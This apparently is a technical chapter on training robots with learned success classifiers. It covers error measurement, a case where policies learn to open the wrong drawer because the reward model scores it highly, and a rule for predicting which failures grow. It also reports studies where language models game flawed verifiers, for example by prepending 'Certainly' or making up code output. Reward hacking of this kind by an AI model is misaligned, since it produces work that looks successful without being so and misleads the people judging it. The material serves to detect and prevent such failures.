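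These experiments tested copying skills, so they don't show that the larger version can protect a vase. Lindner and colleagues also found the backward models hard to train, and they list cases where the state of a room is misleading. A room may be messy because its owner is busy, and a shared room reflects the wishes of several people.

### Whether demonstrations or constraints settle the matter

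A demonstration shows the route as well as the result. If a person carries a book around a vase, the robot has at least one safe route to copy. But the demonstration doesn't show whether the person was avoiding the vase or preferred to walk on the carpet. If the vase is later moved onto the carpet, the robot may stay on the carpet and hit it.

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) studied this ambiguity in corrections to a robot's movement. Dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge and makes its path longer. When a cup stood beside the laptop, none of the tested models learned from such corrections that only the laptop mattered. The researchers then kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead, so only the laptop's position could explain the correction. One model then learned roughly the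 right rule, though others avoided too wide an area. The researchers made all the corrections themselves and have not yet tested the idea with users.

A constraint can state the rule directly, but the robot must be able to detect a violation. Tian and colleagues gave their three reward models a video in which a robot lifted a lid and put it on a table. The lid hit a nearby bowl, which the instruction explicitly prohibited, but all three models still gave high rewards.

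Neither demonstrations nor constraints prevent every hazard. A programmed limit is the most dependable option when the hazard is known and easy to measure, such as too much force or an arm entering a forbidden area. But someone has to think of each hazard, and measuring it can require the work that examples were meant to avoid. Demonstrations help with hazards nobody listed, but only those the demonstrator happened to avoid.

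### Finding the fault

When the classifier gives a good result a low score, either the examples left out that kind of success or they all shared an incidental feature, such as the lighting or the arm's position, that this result lacks. To find out which, someone can change only that feature and score the same result again. If the score changes a lot, the classifier is relying on the incidental feature.

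| Symptom | Likely fault | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier rejects good results of one kind, whatever the lighting or arm position | A missing kind of success | Add examples of that kind from several sittings |
| The training examples score near 1, but similar results from another day score low | A shared accident | Vary the accident, and photograph the unfinished task under the same conditions |
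| A failure scores high, although a person can recognise it in the same image | Missing near misses | Add similar failures as negatives, with and without any staging equipment in view |
| A person beside the robot can see the failure, but nobody can see it in the robot's images | Hidden state | Add a camera or sensor, or make the robot let go before scoring |
| The final state is right, but the recording shows damage or a narrow escape | A side effect that the examples omit | Add a limit the robot can measure, and review whole attempts |

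## Checking that the agent learned the intended task

Someone who uses examples because they can't write a reward has no trusted score for judging the result. The classifier's output can't serve as one, because the policy was trained to increase it. How often the classifier is wrong and what the trained robot does have to be checked by a person or with a sensor that the classifier doesn't use.

### Measuring both kinds of error

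The classifier should be tested on attempts that were not used to train it. These should be whole attempts, preferably from a different session, because neighbouring frames of one video are nearly identical.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the full results of such a test in *GroundedDream*. They train robot policies with rewards from a video classifier inside a *world model*, a network that generates video of what would follow each action. For one set of ten simulated tasks, they trained the classifier on 2,000 attempts, set its threshold with 500 more and tested it on another 500. The simulator supplied the correct labels.

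| | Classifier says success | Classifier says failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 268 | 8 | 276 |
| Real failures | 24 | 200 | 224 |

The classifier labeled 468 of the 500 attempts correctly (93.6%). It mislabeled 8 of the 276 successes (2.9%) and 24 of the 224 failures (10.7%). It therefore counted 292 successes and overestimated the success rate by 3.2 points, at 58.4% instead of 55.2%.

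That bias depends on how good the policy is. If the two error rates stay the same and the true success rate is s, the classifier reports

0.971s + 0.107(1 − s).

| True success rate | Reported success rate | Share of reported successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.0% | 68% |
| 55.2% | 58.4% | 8% |
| 95% | 92.8% | 0.6% |

If an agent early in training succeeds 5% of the time, two thirds of the rewards from this classifier would go to failed attempts. Several of the real robots described earlier started with success rates of 5% to 20%.

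Overall accuracy can hide this. If 95% of attempts fail, a classifier that always answers "failure" is right 95% of the time. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, would be 50% for that classifier and 93.2% for the one in the table. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* reports it when a test set is uneven. (There, a "positive" is a failed attempt, so a false positive is a false alarm about a good one.)

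Small test sets leave the false positive rate very uncertain. Liu, Zhu and colleagues had 15 test attempts for each of their real-robot tasks. Their starting policies succeeded 31% of the time on average, so about ten of the 15 would be failures. Even if a classifier rejected all ten, its true false positive rate could be as high as about 30%. To bring that upper limit below 1%, the classifier would have to reject about 370 failures without a mistake.

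With only success examples, one can use held-out successes to measure how often the classifier rejects good results, but not how often it accepts failures. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) builds a reward from successful demonstrations alone and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of held-out successes passes. Its planned evaluation therefore uses separate failures and near misses to measure false positives.

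### Why the error rate can change during training

The 10.7% false positive rate is an average over the failures in the test set. Suppose that in 20 of the 224 failures the bowl was balanced on the rim of a plate, and that the classifier accepted all 20. It would then have accepted only 4 of the other 204, or 2%. Balancing the bowl on the rim would earn a reward, so the policy would learn to do it more often. Once half of all failures were of this kind, the false positive rate would be 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 2% = 51%, even though the classifier hadn't changed.

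The rate doesn't have to get worse. Liu, Zhu and colleagues took the actions a policy had chosen inside the world model and replayed them in the simulator, using 512 attempts at each of three points in training. They used macro-F1, which weights successes and failures equally, to measure how well the rewards agreed with the real outcomes. It rose from 70% at the start to 73% after 25 rounds and 86% after 50. This was one task and one training run, and the score combines the classifier's mistakes with the world model's. But it shows that a test before training can underestimate later agreement as well as overestimate it.

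### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

People usually decide whether to trust a learned reward by checking whether it scores successes above failures and whether the success rate rises during training. *CriticHack* describes a case that passed both checks even though the robot also learned to do the wrong thing.

The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres while the upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers counted a wrong-drawer failure if the robot failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further. The starting policy, which had learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 simulated attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. During training, its reward was the success probability that Robometer, the instruction-based reward model described earlier, gave the end of each attempt.

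The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points. The last row is a control in which the simulator measured how far the correct drawer had opened.

| Reward | Change in successes | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer (5 runs) | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward (3 runs) | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measurement (5 runs) | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-drawer failures rose in every Robometer run. The control used the same starting policy, training method and number of attempts, so the learned reward must have caused the difference. The success rate also rose, so someone who watched only that would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

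The researchers then ran the simulator-trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row below.

| Policy | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer, had criticised RoboReward for rewarding robots that handled the wrong object. Robometer has a similar fault. When the researchers changed the instruction to "open the top drawer" and scored the same videos again, Robometer still gave higher scores to the attempts that had opened the middle drawer. With an unrelated instruction, "pick up the cup", every score fell almost to zero. The model apparently detected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction meant.

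### How the average hid the fault

The *area under the ROC curve*, or AUROC, is the usual measure of how well a reward separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A perfect reward gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Robometer got 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, but only 0.539, little better than guessing, when the only failures included were wrong-drawer failures.

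Both figures can be true because the first is an average over two kinds of failure. Let λ be the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. A randomly chosen failure is of that kind with probability λ, so

AUROC(all failures) = λ × AUROC(wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(other failures).

Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 were of other kinds, mostly attempts that had made little progress. These were easy to recognise, with an AUROC of 0.914. Since λ is 72/424, or 0.17, the total is

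0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

The easy failures contribute 0.76 to the overall figure, so it would have been 0.76 even if every wrong-drawer attempt had scored above every success. A larger test set with the same mixture of failures would give the same reassuring result.

### Predicting which failures will grow

It may seem that training should favour the wrong drawer only if the wrong drawer earns more than a success. The actual condition is much easier to meet. *CriticHack* derives it from a standard description of reinforcement learning, in which the policy maximises its reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the starting policy produces the attempt τ, r(τ) the reward for that attempt, and β the strength of the penalty. The best policy then produces each attempt with a probability proportional to

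π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β).

Attempts with a high reward become more common, and others become rarer to make room. For a whole class of outcomes c, such as wrong-drawer failures, the share changes from p₀(c) to

p(c) = p₀(c) × E[exp(r/β) | c] / E[exp(r/β)],

where the upper average covers attempts in class c and the lower one covers all attempts. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula becomes

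p(c) ≈ p₀(c) × [1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β].

Here r̄_c is the average reward in class c and r̄ is the average over all attempts. Outcomes in class c therefore become more common whenever r̄_c is above r̄. The next table applies the approximation to the drawer task, with β set to 1 for illustration. In that task, r̄ was 0.32.

| Outcome | Share before training | Average reward | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
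| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 22.7% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 18.1% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | About 0.18 | 59.1% |

Wrong-drawer failures score slightly below successes but far above the average, so both become more common while other failures become rarer. With the penalty adjusted to match the reward gained in training, the exact formula predicted a rise of 9.7 points in successes and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures. Over eight runs, the measured rises were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula accounts only for changes in how often the policy repeats its existing behaviour, but real training also produces new behaviour.

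With a weak penalty, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In a separate set of tests, training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise to steer the robot. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4, which would at least have warned anyone tracking the success rate.

The researchers tested the rule by making predictions before training on a second task, which was to place a bright red cube on a wooden block with another cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the wrong cube took the place of stacking the right one. The researchers therefore compared the scores of wrong stacks with those of correct stacks, not with those of all attempts. Robometer scored stacks made from the second position higher. With a similar-looking cube in that position, wrong stacks averaged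 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the rule predicted that wrong stacks would increase. They rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements the rule predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero in both.

The researchers applied the rule in nine studies, in seven of them before training, and it gave the right direction every time. It needs one labelled batch of the starting policy's attempts. The batches in these studies had between 120 and 512 attempts, while a single training run takes 5,040. The rule would also have worked on the real arm. In videos of the starting policy on that arm, wrong-drawer attempts averaged 0.59, successes 0.34 and all attempts 0.10.

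### Changing the reward

When the rule predicts a problem, fixing it requires changing the reward. Training more gently only slows the problem down. Wrong-drawer failures grew steadily as the policy moved further from its starting point.

One repair in *CriticHack* removes any increase in score that the robot gets from moving objects the instruction doesn't name. After each simulated attempt, a program puts those objects back where they started, re-renders the images and gives them to Robometer. Attempts that opened the upper drawer now appear with that drawer in its original position, and their average score drops from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successful attempts still average 0.61.

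Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as when training on the simulator's measurement. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. On the stacking task, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Re-rendering the images without moving anything back didn't help, so the repair works because it resets the objects.

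A simpler rule gave no reward if any other object had moved more than a millimetre. But 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful attempts had also nudged another drawer by more than that, and training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The researchers also replaced Robometer with a small success classifier for this one task. They trained it on 384 simulator-labeled attempts, 91 of which were successes. This test used a different starting policy. The classifier gave that policy's wrong-drawer attempts a score of 0.05, compared with an average of 0.12, so the rule predicted that these failures wouldn't increase. Over six runs with the classifier, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-drawer failures fell by 1.2 points. Training with Robometer from the same starting policy raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8 points. Multiplying the two rewards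 worked no better than using the small classifier alone.

### False positives that the policy can reach

The rule gives no information about failures that the starting policy never produces. Such a failure matters only if the policy finds it later, and the most evidence about when this happens comes from research on language models. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifiers that make mistakes and conclude that the result of training depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the errors.

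*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) tested how verifier errors affect learning by adding faults to a perfect verifier for arithmetic problems. Random errors mostly just slowed learning. When the verifier accepted answers that were close but wrong, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about training step 50. Almost every answer then earned the reward, so the model had little left to learn from.

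Other versions of the verifier accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly correct working. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and made up the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% under the correct verifier. Rewarding phrases that were rare at first and usually came with wrong answers did little harm, because those phrases tended to disappear.

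The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these results well. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, leaving only those on one side of the correct answer. This lowered the initial error rate but made training go worse, probably because the errors all pushed the model in the same direction.

By contrast, Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete software tests accepted some faulty programs. This inflated the model's training score but hardly changed its accuracy on new problems. The false positives didn't increase over 800 steps because the model hadn't learned to produce them.

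This suggests that starting from good demonstrations would prevent a robot from finding some false positives, such as covering the camera, but the robot may still often find others, such as pulling the drawer next to the right one. These are inferences from results on language models, since none of the surveyed training studies involved a robot.

### What applies to classifiers built from a few examples

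The formula for splitting the AUROC holds for any classifier, including one trained on 80 photographs. The growth rule holds for any reward that stays fixed during training, so it also applies to a frozen success classifier. *CriticHack* didn't test a classifier that keeps learning, like the one in VICE. With that kind of classifier, each wrong-drawer attempt would become a negative example, which should lower the score of such attempts in the next round and might stop the growth.

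The small classifier's success is encouraging, but it had advantages that a handful of success photographs wouldn't provide. Three quarters of its training attempts were failures, and many came from policies that had already trained on learned rewards. The result supports labelling the robot's own failures, but it doesn't show that success examples alone would be enough. A classifier trained on photographs avoids errors in interpreting instructions because it isn't given any, but it could still label the wrong drawer a success if its negative examples included no such near misses.

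It is also unknown how well the rule works for a robot that starts from scratch. Such a robot may open no drawers in its first 500 attempts, so there would be nothing to compare until it had learned to do something that resembles the task. Re-rendering is also hard to apply outside a simulator, because a camera can't show what a scene would have looked like with one drawer pushed back.

### Checks before, during and after training

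The following procedure combines these results. The first four steps come before training.

1. Write down what counts as success and list the failures that resemble it, such as the wrong object, the wrong place or an unfinished placement. The definition should say whether a brief success counts. *SOLE-R1* (2026) counts an attempt if the condition holds at any moment, which suits lifting an object but would accept a book that falls off the shelf a second later.
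2. Run the starting policy at least 100 times and have a person label each attempt as a success or as a particular kind of failure, without seeing the classifier's score. If the policy can't yet do anything like the task, stage the likely failures and repeat this step once it can.
3. Measure the share of successes that the classifier misses and the share of failures that it accepts, separately for each kind of failure. Keep these attempts out of the classifier's training data.
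4. Compare the average reward for each kind of failure with the average for the attempts it competes with. If it is higher, add labelled failures of that kind or change the reward, then repeat the check on new attempts.

During training, the person needs to look at two different samples.

5. At regular intervals, label a random sample of recent attempts and measure both error rates again. Count each kind of failure separately, because a rising success rate can hide one that is growing.
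6. Look at the highest-scoring attempts as well. In one of *CriticHack*'s collections of about 21,000 attempts, 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest had opened the wrong drawer. These attempts can't be used to estimate an error rate, since they aren't a random sample, but they show early what the policy is being rewarded for.
7. If the classifier's score rises while the success rate judged by people doesn't, pause and correct the reward. Occasional correct feedback may not be enough. In Egashira and colleagues' tests, using the correct verifier on one step in ten largely repaired the milder cases, but preventing a collapse took every second step, and the model usually kept its bad habit anyway.

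After training, the classifier should play no part in the verdict.

8. Test the policy with its exploration switched off, from starting positions like those it will meet in use. Judge success with people or with a measurement that neither the policy nor the classifier had access to.
9. Test the starting policy in the same way, alternating the two so that changes in lighting or equipment affect both equally. Use enough trials to notice the failures that matter. At the rates measured on the real arm, 20 trials would show about two wrong-drawer failures before training and five after it, which could easily be chance. With 120 trials, the counts were 10 and 29.
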